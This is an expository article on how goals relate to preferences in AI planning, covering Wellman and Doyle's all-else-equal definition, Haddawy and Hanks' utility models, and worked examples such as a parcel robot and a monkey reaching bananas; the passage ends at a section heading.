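# What it means for an agent to have a goal: defining goals by preferences or starting from goals

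## Goals, preferences and why the simplest definition fails

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about, such as food for a hungry animal, checkmate for a chess player, or a parcel at the right door for a delivery robot. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person or a program. Two common ways to describe an agent's aims are to list its goals and to rank everything that could happen from better to worse. Theorists of choice call such a ranking the agent's preferences. Computer scientists who write planning programs have mostly used goals, while economists and decision theorists have mostly used preferences.

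Both descriptions can apply to the same agent, so we need an account of how they relate. Around 1990, two pairs of researchers began to develop one from opposite starting points. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, started from preferences and asked which conditions count as goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, started from a list of goals and built a numerical measure of success around it. The choice of starting point matters to designers who have to tell a machine what to do, and to anyone trying to work out the goals of a machine that has already learned its behaviour.

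Both pairs had to find an alternative to the same obvious definition, under which an agent has a goal when every outcome that satisfies the goal is better for that agent than every outcome that does not.

### Outcomes, preferences and utility

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building, and all that matters is whether the parcel arrives and whether the battery is full or empty at the end. The trip then has four possible outcomes.

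| Outcome | Parcel | Battery at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | arrives | full | 1 |
| B | arrives | empty | 0.7 |
| C | does not arrive | full | 0.4 |
| D | does not arrive | empty | 0 |

An outcome is a complete description of everything the agent cares about that its action could affect. It may describe only the state of the world when the robot stops, or the whole history of the trip. Wellman and Doyle allow either, as long as the description is complete in this sense. If the robot also had reason to avoid scratching the walls, four outcomes would be too few. A proposition is the set of outcomes in which a given statement is true. "The parcel arrives" is the set {A, B}, and "the battery ends full" is {A, C}.

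The preference order is the agent's ranking of the outcomes, with ties allowed. X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good as Y". The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and is indifferent between them when both hold. Wellman and Doyle assume that the order is complete, so that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for any two outcomes, and transitive, so that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together give X ≽ Z. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each cup ties with the next, yet a drinker may clearly prefer the first to the last, which transitivity rules out. The best-known defence of transitivity is that somebody whose strict preferences run in a circle would pay a little for each swap around the circle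 and lose money to end up with what she had at the start.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the robot always knew exactly what its actions would lead to, only the order of the numbers would matter, and 100, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as the figures in the table. But most actions have uncertain results, so an agent has to choose between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to settle such choices. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of someone who chooses a plan that usually does adequately over one that usually does brilliantly, because the brilliant plan ends in catastrophe when it fails.

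So the sizes of the numbers have to reflect how the robot ranks gambles. A utility of 0.7 for B means that the robot is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of D. The value of any other prospect is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An even chance of A or D has expected utility 0.5, so it is worse than getting B for certain and better than getting C for certain.

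Utilities are now derived from preferences. Economists once did the reverse, treating utility as a quantity of pleasure and reasoning that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such a quantity. Later Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, constructed utility functions that only represent a preference order. In this modern sense, B's higher utility doesn't explain why the robot prefers B to C, because it only records that preference.

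### The goal of classical planning

As Haddawy and Hanks describe it, a classical planning program takes three inputs: a description of the initial state of the world, a description of the states that should hold at the end, and a set of operators that change one state into another. The second input is the goal. It divides the possible final states into successes and failures, and all plans that end in a success are equally good.

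The field's stock example is a monkey in a room with bananas hanging out of reach and a movable box on the floor. *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) describes how a program represents this. Assertions record where the monkey, the box and the bananas are. Each of the four operators (walk, push, climb, consume) has preconditions that must hold before it is used, a list of assertions to delete and a list to add. The goal is the single assertion that the monkey has eaten. A program can work backwards from this goal. Only "consume" adds that assertion, and it requires the monkey to be where the bananas are. Climbing would get the monkey to that height if the box were underneath, pushing would put the box there, and walking would bring the monkey to the box. The plan is therefore to walk, push, climb and then consume.

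A major practical advantage of goals is that a planner can use the formula that defines success to identify relevant operators before any plan is complete. A ranking of outcomes doesn't provide this guidance. In the worst case, as Haddawy and Hanks point out, the ranking is a black box that the planner can use only to find out which of two outcomes is better. The planner then has to propose two whole plans, generate every outcome of each, submit them for comparison, discard the worse plan and start again, with no information about how to improve the better one.

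Unsurprisingly, planning researchers kept using goals. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that reported planning algorithms and stated clearly enough what counted as success. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if and only if the goal held at the end.

But plans that achieve the same goal can differ in other ways that matter. Feldman's room has four boxes at different distances, and a plan using any of them ends with a fed monkey, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one. Feldman then assigns a value of 200 to eating and subtracts one unit per unit of distance walked, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating, which makes one box better than the others. He next supposes that some boxes are cardboard and will collapse under the monkey. Now a more distant box may be worth the walk if it is more likely to be wooden.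 With his figures, the monkey should switch from the best-placed box to a particular rival when the rival's chance of being wooden is higher by more than 0.11. A goal alone cannot express this trade-off between effort and reliability. It also provides no way to rank plans when none can guarantee success, since they all fall short in the same way.

### Desire and commitment

Wellman and Doyle ask of such programs, "What does it mean to say that an agent has a goal"? Before answering, they separate two things that a planner combines when it adopts a goal: treating certain states as desirable and committing itself to pursuing them.

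In both people and machines, desire and commitment can occur separately. Somebody may like the idea of speaking Portuguese but never start learning it. The monkey's plan commits it to getting the box under the bananas, although a box there is worth nothing to the monkey except as a step towards food. Commitment is useful in planning because a program that has fixed on one goal can ignore most of what it might otherwise consider. Wellman and Doyle nevertheless give an account of desirability only. They say openly that it is a partial account of how planners use goals, and refer readers interested in intention to the work of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque.

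### Every success above every failure

If we consider only desirability, the most direct way to define a goal is to suppose that there are just two outcomes, success and failure, and that the agent prefers success. Any utility function that gives success the higher number represents this preference. With more than two outcomes, success and failure become sets of outcomes, but a preference order ranks only single outcomes. Logicians call the problem of extending the order to sets the lifting problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists several ways to do this. The most demanding one corresponds to the obvious definition of a goal, by which a proposition p is a goal when every outcome in p is at least as good as every outcome outside it.

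Wellman and Doyle test the definition on a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has them differ in how long it took, how many bananas it got, how good they were, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Some outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than some without. In Feldman's figures, eating is worth 200, minus 20 for climbing and 5 for the act of eating, which leaves 175. If staying put counts as zero, a monkey that loses more than 175 by walking and pushing ends up fed but worse off than if it had never moved. Having bananas therefore fails the definition, though it is hard to think of a better candidate for a hungry monkey's goal.

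Wellman and Doyle add that an observer who judged the monkey only by its goal would consider it perfectly rational, even though it could exhaust itself for a single bad banana.

People mean something weaker than this when they state a preference between kinds of thing. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife, while they were choosing furniture, that a round table is better than a square one. He did not mean that every round table is better than every square one, whatever their height, wood or price.

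A less demanding way of lifting, also in the encyclopedia's list, requires only that for every failure there be some success at least as good. The monkey meets this requirement, since a quick and plentiful meal is as good as anything that can happen without bananas. But when the set of outcomes is finite, the rule only compares the best success with the best failure and ignores how the other outcomes rank. This makes it too weak to be useful to a designer. A robot that ranked A first, D second, and B and C last would have both "the parcel arrives" and "the battery ends full" as goals, even though it would rather fail at both than at one.

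The demanding definition does fit one sort of goal. If every outcome in p is at least as good as every outcome outside it, then p is the part of the ranking above some cutoff. Herbert Simon's 1955 theory of "satisficing" treats goals this way, as aspiration levels. The agent decides how good an outcome has to be and stops looking when it finds one that is good enough. But an aspiration level is a threshold on how good the outcome is overall, whereas "have bananas" picks out one feature of the outcome among many.

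### Two goals at once

The robot's goal of delivering the parcel passes the demanding test, because both outcomes in which the parcel arrives (1 and 0.7) are better than both in which it does not (0.4 and 0). Suppose the designer now adds a second goal, that the battery should end full. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved what follows from adding such a goal, in a theorem they labelled "No tradeoffs".

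Let p be "the parcel arrives" and q be "the battery ends full", and suppose both are goals in the demanding sense. In outcome B, p is true and q is false, and in outcome C the reverse holds.

1. B lies in p and C lies outside p. Since p is a goal, B ≽ C.
2. C lies in q and B lies outside q. Since q is a goal, C ≽ B.
3. Both comparisons hold, so the agent is indifferent between B and C.

The robot in the table prefers a delivered parcel and an empty battery (0.7) to an undelivered parcel and a full battery (0.4), so a full battery cannot be one of its goals on this definition. Yet the robot would rather have a full battery both when the parcel arrives (1 against 0.7) and when it does not (0.4 against 0).

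The proof also works with more than four outcomes. Let X and Y be any two outcomes that have p without q, perhaps differing in how damaged the parcel is, and let Z be any outcome that has q without p. By the argument above, X and Y each tie with Z, so by transitivity they tie with each other. An agent with two such goals must therefore be indifferent among all outcomes that achieve exactly one of them, whatever else differs. Doyle and colleagues need only transitivity for this, not a complete ranking.

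The result looks stranger with more goals. The theorem allows only three grades of outcome, which satisfy all of the goals, some of them, or none. Outcomes in the middle grade all tie, so an agent with ten independent goals would be indifferent between achieving nine of them and achieving one. Haddawy and Hanks give the everyday example of a request to bring three books from the library, or the other two if one is out. If each book is a separate goal in the demanding sense, a robot that returns with two has done no better than a robot that returns with one. If the three books form a single goal, the definition requires only that bringing all three be at least as good as bringing fewer, and does not determine whether two books are worth the trip.

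*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) restates the theorem under a weaker condition, which is that each goal in a pair can be achieved without the other. Almost any two things a person might want at once meet this condition. In the paper's example, a job seeker says that high pay is better than low pay and that short hours are better than long ones. Read in the demanding way, these two remarks commit her to ranking a well-paid job with long hours equal to a badly paid job with short hours, so she cannot prefer the well-paid one without contradicting herself.

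This last consequence may be the worst one for a designer. People usually specify their general wishes first, and decide which should give way only when the wishes conflict. The demanding definition settles that second question before they reach it. Requiring successes to be strictly better than failures makes matters worse, because steps 1 and 2 then put B strictly above C and C strictly above B, which no ranking can do.

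The idea of an aspiration level explains why the theorem is unavoidable. If goals are thresholds on a single ranking, any outcome that meets the higher of two thresholds also meets the lower one. Two goals can be independent of each other only if they disagree solely about outcomes that are tied in the ranking.

### Raising the chance of success

Choosing the plan most likely to succeed, regardless of the quality of the success, agrees with maximising expected utility only under very restrictive conditions. Haddawy and Hanks first published this result in 1990. It weakens a possible defence of the simple picture, that it still works for an agent with one goal.

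They call an outcome a chronicle, meaning a complete specification of the state of the world over time, one way in which a plan might play out. A plan gives each chronicle c a probability P(c | plan). The probability that the plan achieves goal G is the sum of these probabilities over the chronicles in which G holds at the end:

P(G | plan) = Σ P(c | plan), over all c in which G holds at the end.

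The expected utility of the plan is a sum over all chronicles, each weighted by its utility U(c):

EU(plan) = Σ U(c) · P(c | plan).

Haddawy and Hanks require that, of any two plans, the one more likely to succeed also has the higher expected utility. This holds only for utility functions that give every success the same value and every failure the same lower value.

If a utility function assigns h to every success and a lower value l to every failure, the expected utility of a plan is l + (h − l) · P(G | plan), so plans with a higher probability of success always have higher expected utility. No other kind of utility function guarantees this. Suppose two successful chronicles differ in utility by d. One plan leads to the better chronicle with probability one half, and otherwise to a particular failure. Another leads to the worse chronicle with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise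 to the same failure. The second plan is more likely to succeed, but the first gains d/2 from its better successes, so it has the higher expected utility when the difference in probability is small enough. The same construction works when two failures differ in utility. The argument assumes that every such gamble is open to the agent as a plan. An agent with only a few plans may find that maximizing expected utility and maximizing the probability of success lead to the same choice, even with a different kind of utility function.

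They can disagree, sometimes widely. For example, the robot might have two possible routes. Plan 1 takes a short, steep ramp that always empties the battery, and delivers the parcel with probability 0.6. Plan 2 takes a longer, level corridor past a charging point, so the battery always ends full, and delivers the parcel with probability 0.5.

| | Chance that the parcel arrives | Utility if it arrives | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
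|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (ramp) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Plan 2 (corridor) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

An agent that maximises the probability of its goal takes the ramp, while one that maximises expected utility takes the corridor. The corridor's expected utility is much higher, and the ramp would only match it, at 0.7, if it guaranteed delivery. Yet the parcel's delivery passed the demanding test for this robot, because every outcome in which the parcel arrives is better than every outcome in which it doesn't. So the obvious definition excludes ordinary goals such as the monkey's bananas, and even when a goal satisfies it, the agent may do badly by pursuing that goal single-mindedly.

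Some games come close to the two-valued case. In chess, it is reasonable to judge a mid-game position by the probability of winning from it, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. Wellman and Doyle accept this only as an approximation, because a draw is worth something and the value of a win depends on the match or tournament.

Haddawy and Hanks (1990) allowed utility to take approximately two values by bounding how much it may vary among the successes and among the failures. In the robot example, successes have utilities between 0.7 and 1, and failures between 0 and 0.4. A plan that succeeds with probability x is therefore worth at least 0.7x, and a plan that succeeds with probability y is worth at most y + 0.4(1 − y). If y is 0.1, that maximum is 0.46, so any rival with a success probability above about 0.66 is certain to be better. If y is 0.5 or more, no rival is certain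 to be better on its success probability alone, even if it never fails. Wellman and Doyle object more generally that when an agent has several goals or competing concerns, the other features of the outcome can vary so much that no fixed bounds for a single goal will hold.

### Two repairs

One response is to drop goals and plan directly for expected utility. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe decision-theoretic planning, the study of how to find courses of action with high expected utility in problems that may have no well-defined goal state. But without a goal, a program can no longer work backwards, as it could from the bananas to the box, and neither Wellman and Doyle nor Haddawy and Hanks were willing to give up that ability.

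Wellman and Doyle keep goals as yes-or-no conditions but weaken the preference requirement. They define a goal as a proposition the agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal, so they compare only outcomes that differ solely in whether the goal holds. Under this definition, a full battery is a goal for the robot because it prefers A to B and C to D, regardless of how B compares with C.

Haddawy and Hanks change the goals so that a plan may satisfy one partly or late, and the fuel and time the plan uses count against it. The designer supplies a scale for each of these factors and combines them into a utility function. On the library errand, two books can then be worth more than one. Wellman and Doyle start with preferences and define a goal as a true statement about them, whereas Haddawy and Hanks have the designer write down the goals first and calculate from them whether the robot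 prefers the ramp or the corridor.

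## Wellman and Doyle's definition: better than its opposite, all else being equal

To compare outcomes that differ only in whether a goal holds, we have to separate the goal from everything else in the outcome. Wellman and Doyle do this with a framing, which describes each outcome as a list of attribute values. The simplest framing for a proposition p has two attributes, one for whether p is true and one, the residual, for everything else the agent cares about. If the hungry monkey cares only about food and injury, and p is "the monkey has bananas", then the residual is whether the monkey is hurt.

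### The definition

The following procedure shows whether p is a goal.

1. Take any value r of the residual.
2. Check that r can occur both with p and without p. If it cannot, r gives no comparison, so move on to another value.
3. If it can, check that the agent finds p with r at least as good as not-p with r.
4. Repeat this for every value of the residual. If p never fails at step 3, it is a goal.

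A goal is strict if at least one of these preferences is strict. Wellman and Doyle instead call p a strict goal if p is a goal and not-p is not. The two definitions agree when the ranking is complete, because not-p then fails to be a goal exactly when the agent strictly prefers p for some value of the residual.

Suppose the monkey's utilities are as follows.

| | Unhurt | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 10 | 3 |
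| No bananas | 6 | 0 |

Within each column the monkey's health is the same, so the relevant comparisons are 10 with 6 and 3 with 0. The outcome with bananas is better both times, so bananas are a strict goal. The monkey would still rather be unhurt without bananas (6) than hurt with them (3), which was enough to disqualify bananas under the obvious definition. That comparison doesn't count here because the two outcomes differ in health as well as in food.

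Being unhurt is a strict goal too, since 10 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 0. So the monkey has two independent goals and still prefers one partial success to the other. This is impossible for goals in the demanding sense, by the "No tradeoffs" theorem.

The definition depends only on the order of the utilities. Utilities of 100, 99, 1 and 0 would give the monkey the same two goals, so we can know that something is a goal without knowing how much it matters to the agent. In the table, bananas add 4 to the utility of an unhurt monkey and 3 to that of a hurt one. Some planning programs instead give each goal a fixed bonus, which could not reproduce these figures. Wellman and Doyle accept that such bonuses are consistent with their definition, but think the bonuses go far beyond what people ordinarily mean when they state a goal.

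Wellman and Doyle picture a goal as a direction along one dimension of the outcome. Moving the outcome in that direction, with everything else held fixed, never lowers utility. This also applies to features with more than two values, such as the cost of an activity, as long as the agent prefers a lower cost whatever else is true.

### Indifference and reversal

The definition lets the agent be indifferent to p for some values of the residual, but it never lets the agent prefer not-p.

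Suppose an injury leaves the monkey unable to eat. A hurt monkey gains nothing from bananas, so both outcomes in the right-hand column are worth 0. Bananas are still a strict goal, because the monkey still strictly prefers having them in the left-hand column. If the definition required a strict preference in every column, bananas would no longer be a goal, and neither would most other things that anybody wants, since nearly everything makes no difference in some circumstances. Overlooking those circumstances is harmless, because an agent that has p in them is no worse off than it would be without p.

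Suppose instead that bananas attract a leopard, which only an unhurt monkey can escape. Being hurt with bananas is worth −5, and being hurt without them is still worth 0. Bananas are now better if the monkey is unhurt and worse if it is hurt, so neither having them nor lacking them is a goal. If the definition allowed such cases, a planner that knew bananas were a goal would still have to find out whether the monkey was hurt before it could tell whether having them was better. Because the definition excludes such cases, the planner knows that achieving a goal is better than not achieving it, all else being equal, without knowing the rest of the outcome.

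Decision analysts have a similar condition called preferential independence, under which an agent's ranking of the values of one attribute does not depend on the values of the others. Wellman and Doyle note that the usual version is stricter than theirs because it rules out preferring bananas in one column while being indifferent in the other.

Oddly, because the definition allows indifference, "the box is red" and "the box is not red" are both goals for a monkey that never cares what colour the box is. Neither is a strict goal, so a designer who wants to know what the agent actually wants should look at strict goals. But even a strict goal may be trivial, because a single strict preference is enough to make a goal strict, even if it applies only in circumstances that hardly ever arise.

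### All else equal or all else normal

Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, a single reversal of preference, however improbable, also disqualifies a goal. If leopards come by once in a hundred years, most people would still say that the monkey's goal is to have bananas and would treat the leopard as an exception. But the definition implies that having bananas is not a goal, at least when the framing records leopards and injuries as separate attributes.

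An alternative is to read a statement of preference as holding when all else is normal. Boutilier, in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), developed a logic for both what is normal and what the agent prefers, and derived goals from the two together. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy, in *Everything Else Being Equal* (2009), separate the two readings. They give a logic for "all other things being equal" and associate "all other things being normal" with cases where some further fact can defeat a preference.

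Doyle and Wellman compared their reading with Boutilier's in 1994, while they were still working out how the two were related. They thought that Boutilier's better captures the way people state preferences as defaults, with exceptions left unsaid. Their own can express preferences that hold in every context, including unlikely ones. If "coffee is better than no coffee" applies only in normal conditions, it gives a robot no guidance during a fire. If it applies all else being equal, it must also be true during a fire, or the designer was wrong to assert it. The equality reading rules out many goals that people would casually accept, but a planner can use the rest without first deciding whether conditions are normal.

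Designers can also write the exception into the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic describes a widely used way to do this, the conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of the outcome, the designer lists the other features that affect the preference for it and ranks its values for every combination of those features. For bananas, the monkey's CP-net would rank having them above lacking them when there is no leopard, and could reverse the ranking when there is a leopard and the monkey is hurt. Each comparison still holds everything else fixed. The designer also doesn't have to rank whole outcomes, which number more than a million with only twenty yes-or-no features.

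### Preferences before goals

Wellman and Doyle's central claim is that an agent's preferences among the possible results of its plans are fundamental, and that goals are a useful approximation to those preferences. On this view, saying that the monkey has bananas as a goal means describing a pattern in how it ranks outcomes. The monkey needs nothing further, such as a stored list with "bananas" on it.

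Once we have chosen a framing, the ranking determines the goals, but different rankings can give the same goals. If we swap the 6 and the 3 in the monkey's table, bananas and being unhurt are both still strict goals, but the monkey would now accept an injury to get bananas, which it would not have done before. A designer who knew only the two goals could not tell which ranking the monkey had. Doyle and Wellman accept this limitation. They contrast their work with that of Haddawy and Hanks, who specify the form of the utility function and so get more information about preferences, but have to assume more.

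If preferences come first, a stated goal can be a mistake. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, give the example of Aethelred, who visits a planning expert. He has various preferences and beliefs about his future, including a growing unease about his health, but he mentions only one part of this when he says, "I want to retire at age 60." A good adviser might explore what would follow from that goal, but would also be willing to challenge it. The challenge makes sense because Aethelred has other preferences to test the goal against. If he wanted nothing else, the adviser could only tell him how to achieve it.

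The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar reading in slides from a 2019 talk, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019). He asks what "fetch some coffee" means to a robot that is very uncertain about people's preferences. He answers that the instruction suggests coffee has a higher value than the robot would have expected beforehand, all else being equal. The comparison is slightly different, because Wellman and Doyle compare having coffee with not having it, while Russell compares the value of coffee with an earlier estimate. But on either reading the robot learns about only one feature of the outcome, and it should not conclude that the person wants coffee whatever else happens.

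Wellman and Doyle still want planners to use goals, because maximising expected utility directly seems to require a great deal of computation. A goal narrows the search and lets a planner stop as soon as it finds a plan that achieves the goal, without comparing that plan with every alternative. Their definition lets a designer check whether these shortcuts serve the agent's preferences, by asking whether the things the program treats as goals are better than their opposites.

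### Desirable, but perhaps not worth pursuing

The definition requires an agent to find a goal desirable, but not to commit to pursuing it. A monkey sitting safely on the ground therefore still has the goal of being unhurt, even though it may not need to do anything to stay that way. The definition also doesn't refer to the agent's present situation, so a goal remains a goal after the agent achieves it or when pursuing it is no longer worthwhile.

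Wellman and Doyle also point out that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because doing so may change other things too. Suppose the monkey with the utilities in the table can stay on the ground, unhurt and without bananas, for a utility of 6. If it climbs, it is certain to get bananas but has a 0.6 chance of falling and hurting itself. The expected utility of climbing is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, so the monkey should stay on the ground. Bananas are a strict goal whatever the chance of injury, but climbing is better only if that chance is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

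Some theories of desire lead to a different conclusion. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the outcomes in which it is true, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the proposition is true. If climbing is the only way to get bananas, and a monkey that does not climb stays unhurt, then having bananas scores 5.8 and lacking them scores 6, so having bananas is less desirable. Doyle and colleagues grant that ordinary desires can depend on probabilities in this way, but they think some situations call for reasoning about desires separately from beliefs. This helps when the facts change. If somebody brings a ladder, the monkey has to revise its estimate of the risk but not its goals.

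So a planner needs a further basis for deciding which goals to pursue. Theories of intention supply one by treating commitment as a distinct attitude. Matteo Cristani and his co-authors try to stay closer to preferences in *Rationale behind the concept of goal*. They represent an agent's preferences as sequences of alternative acceptable outcomes, and use the agent's beliefs and norms to select its desires, goals and intentions from those sequences. This suggests that an account of commitment can start from preferences, although it also needs beliefs and norms that the preferences don't supply.

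### Comparing any two propositions

The 1991 definition compares a proposition only with its own negation. A designer may also want to say that delivering the parcel matters more than keeping the battery full. Later in 1991, Doyle and colleagues published a logic of relative desire, which can compare any two propositions.

Philosophers had already defined "good" as "better than its negation", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences traces to a 1919 paper by Albert Brogan. The entry also describes a rival definition, which Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed in 1966. Under it, something is good only if it is better than something neutral, meaning something neither better nor worse than its own negation. The two definitions can disagree about the absence of bad things. Not having a toothache is better than having one, so it is good on Brogan's definition,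 but one might think it is no better than something neutral, and then it isn't good on Chisholm and Sosa's. Brogan's definition seems more useful for planning, since a robot should treat avoiding damage as a goal even if being undamaged is no better than neutral.

Comparing two different propositions also requires choosing how to read the preference. As the same encyclopedia entry notes, someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat could mean several things, because she could have both. She may mean that a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog, or, if she already has a cat, that she would like a dog as well. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 took the first reading, as do Doyle and colleagues. Doyle and Wellman explain that if both outcomes include a dog, the only difference left to judge is whether there is a cat, so the comparison is no longer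 between dogs and cats.

In the logic of relative desire, an outcome assigns true or false to each of a list of basic statements. The agent desires p over q, written p ≥ q, if it finds every outcome with p and without q at least as good as every outcome with q and without p, whenever the two outcomes agree on every basic statement irrelevant to p and q. For the parcel robot, "the parcel arrives" ≥ "the battery ends full", because a delivered parcel with an empty battery (0.7) is better than an undelivered parcel with a full one (0.4). A proposition p is a desire if p ≥ not-p, and a strict desire if not-p ≥ p does not also hold. When p is a basic statement, this is again the all-else-equal definition of a goal.

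Von Wright had also held all other features constant when he compared two states of affairs. Doyle and Wellman acknowledge that his definition was very similar to theirs. But they argue that he did not address how hard it is to specify what "all else" includes, and that his logic therefore supports only the simplest inferences.

Doyle and colleagues proved several rules for drawing conclusions about desires. In the table, a, b and c stand for basic statements or their negations, each about a different matter, such as whether the monkey has bananas, is unhurt or is dry. Some of the rules also hold for more complicated propositions.

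| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | a ≥ b | not-b ≥ not-a |
| Refinement | a ≥ b | (a and c) ≥ (b and c) |
| Amalgamation | (a and c) ≥ (b and c), and (a and not-c) ≥ (b and not-c) | a ≥ b |
| Transitivity | a ≥ b and b ≥ c | a ≥ c |
| Entailment of desires | a is a desire and b ≥ a | b is a desire |
| Conjunction | a and b are both desires | "a and b" is a desire |
| Disjunction | a and b are both desires | "a or b" is a desire |

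Contraposition follows immediately because both statements compare outcomes that have a but not b with outcomes that have b but not a. Amalgamation is a form of argument by cases. If the monkey desires bananas over being unhurt both when it is dry and when it is wet, then it desires bananas over being unhurt.

Under the rule about entailment of desires, anything desired over a desire is also a desire. Suppose that bananas are a desire and that the monkey desires being unhurt over having bananas. Being unhurt with bananas is then at least as good as being unhurt without them, which is at least as good as being hurt with them. So when the monkey has bananas, being unhurt is at least as good as being hurt. Being unhurt without bananas is also at least as good as being hurt with them, which is at least as good as being hurt without them. So the same is true when the monkey has no bananas, and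 being unhurt is a desire. The argument needs no utilities or probabilities, so a program could use it given only two general statements about what somebody wants.

### Desiring the inevitable and the impossible

Some of the logic's results are strange. The tautology "the monkey has bananas or does not have them" counts as a desire because no outcome makes it false, so nothing could make it fail the test. A contradiction such as "the monkey both has and lacks bananas" also counts as a desire, because no outcome makes it true. Neither is a strict desire. Doyle and colleagues left open whether any reasonable theory of this kind could avoid counting them as desires.

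The oddity also affects comparisons between propositions when one implies the other. "The monkey has bananas and is unhurt" implies "the monkey has bananas", so no outcome satisfies the first without the second. The logic therefore ranks each at least as high as the other, even though the monkey would surely rather hear that the first was true.

It also explains why transitivity fails for propositions in general. Any proposition p is desired over a tautology, and a tautology is desired over any proposition q, because there are no outcomes to compare in either case. If transitivity held without restriction, every proposition would be desired over every other, and the logic would be useless. These problems seem manageable for a designer if the program adopts only strict desires as targets. A program that adopted every weak desire as a target might try to achieve a contradiction.

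### When the parts of a goal are not goals

The conjunction rule allows a planner to combine two desires into one. Planners more often do the opposite and split a goal into parts. Given the goal "p and q", a typical planner makes p and q separate subgoals and looks for ways to achieve each. Doyle and colleagues show that the parts need not be desires even when the whole goal is one.

Their counterexample has four outcomes, which the agent ranks from best to worst: both p and q, neither, p alone, q alone. A household replacing its fridge might have this ranking if p is "the new fridge arrives" and q is "the old fridge goes". The household would most like both to happen. Otherwise, it would rather keep the old fridge than have two fridges blocking the kitchen, and having no fridge would be worst.

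"p and q" is a strict desire, because having both is better than each of the other three outcomes. But p is not a desire, because the household wants the new fridge to arrive if the old one goes, but would rather it did not arrive if the old one stays. q is not a desire either, because losing the old fridge is good only if the new one arrives. The opposites of p and q also are not desires, because it is worse for the new fridge not to arrive if the old one goes, and worse for the old one to stay if the new one arrives.

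Splitting the goal can therefore lead a planner to make things worse. For example, the four outcomes could have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0, in the order just stated, and delivery and removal could each succeed independently with probability 0.6. If the household does nothing, it gets a utility of 6.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Attempt both, whatever happens to the other | 5.28 |
| Attempt removal, then delivery only if removal succeeded | 6.00 |
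| Attempt delivery, then removal only if delivery succeeded | 6.72 |

A planner that treats p and q as separate goals has no reason to avoid the plan in the top row, which is worse than doing nothing. Waiting for the delivery before removing the old fridge makes the exchange worthwhile, but to find that plan the planner needs the household's ranking of the partial successes, which it cannot infer from the fact that "p and q" is a goal.

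Goals of the form "p or q" raise a similar problem. Suppose somebody needs a taxi and can call either of two firms. One taxi is best, two are a nuisance, and none is worst. "A taxi comes from the first firm or the second" is a strict desire. But "a taxi comes from the first firm" is not a desire, because that taxi would be unwelcome if the other firm's were already on its way. A planner will do well here if it calls one firm and stops when a taxi arrives, but will end up with two taxis if it keeps both calls as standing goals.

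Classical planners avoid this difficulty by assuming that only complete success matters, so achieving p alone or q alone is no better or worse than achieving neither. Then p is a strict goal, because achieving it turns failure into success when q holds and makes no difference when q does not. The same is true of q. Subgoaling becomes unsafe only when some partial successes are worse than doing nothing, as often happens outside textbook problems.

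Doyle and colleagues identify two risks for a program that splits goals without checking the parts. While carrying out a plan, it may make choices that conflict with the preferences it is supposed to serve. Or the splitting may introduce assumptions that change those preferences. For example, a program that adopts "the new fridge arrives" as a goal acts as if the household would rather have two fridges than one, though nobody told it so.

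Doyle and Wellman still see a use for subgoals, because splitting a goal can be a good way to search for a plan even when the parts are not worth achieving by themselves. In their example, someone looking for the "tallest smartest Patagonians" could reasonably start with the tallest Patagonians and the smartest ones, even though the people she wants may be neither. The danger is in acting on one part before the other is secure. To avoid it, the designer has to specify how each partial success compares with leaving things as they are.

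## How the description of outcomes decides what counts as a goal

An all-else-equal comparison requires two outcomes that differ only in whether the goal is achieved. Whether two outcomes meet this condition depends on which features we use to describe them. The same person with the same preferences can therefore have a goal under one list of features and lack it under another.

### Framings

A framing must give different outcomes different lists of attribute values. Wellman and Doyle treat framings as alternative ways of naming outcomes, so a new framing doesn't change which outcomes are possible or how the agent ranks them.

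A framing is exact if every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. Suppose we describe where a traveller ends up by two attributes, "in Paris" and "in France". This framing is not exact, because nobody can be in Paris without being in France. A framing is redundant if the value of one attribute always follows from the values of the others. Recording the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit would be redundant, because each figure follows from the other. The Paris and France framing is not redundant, because someone in France may or may not be in Paris, and someone outside Paris may or may not be in France.

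### The raincoat

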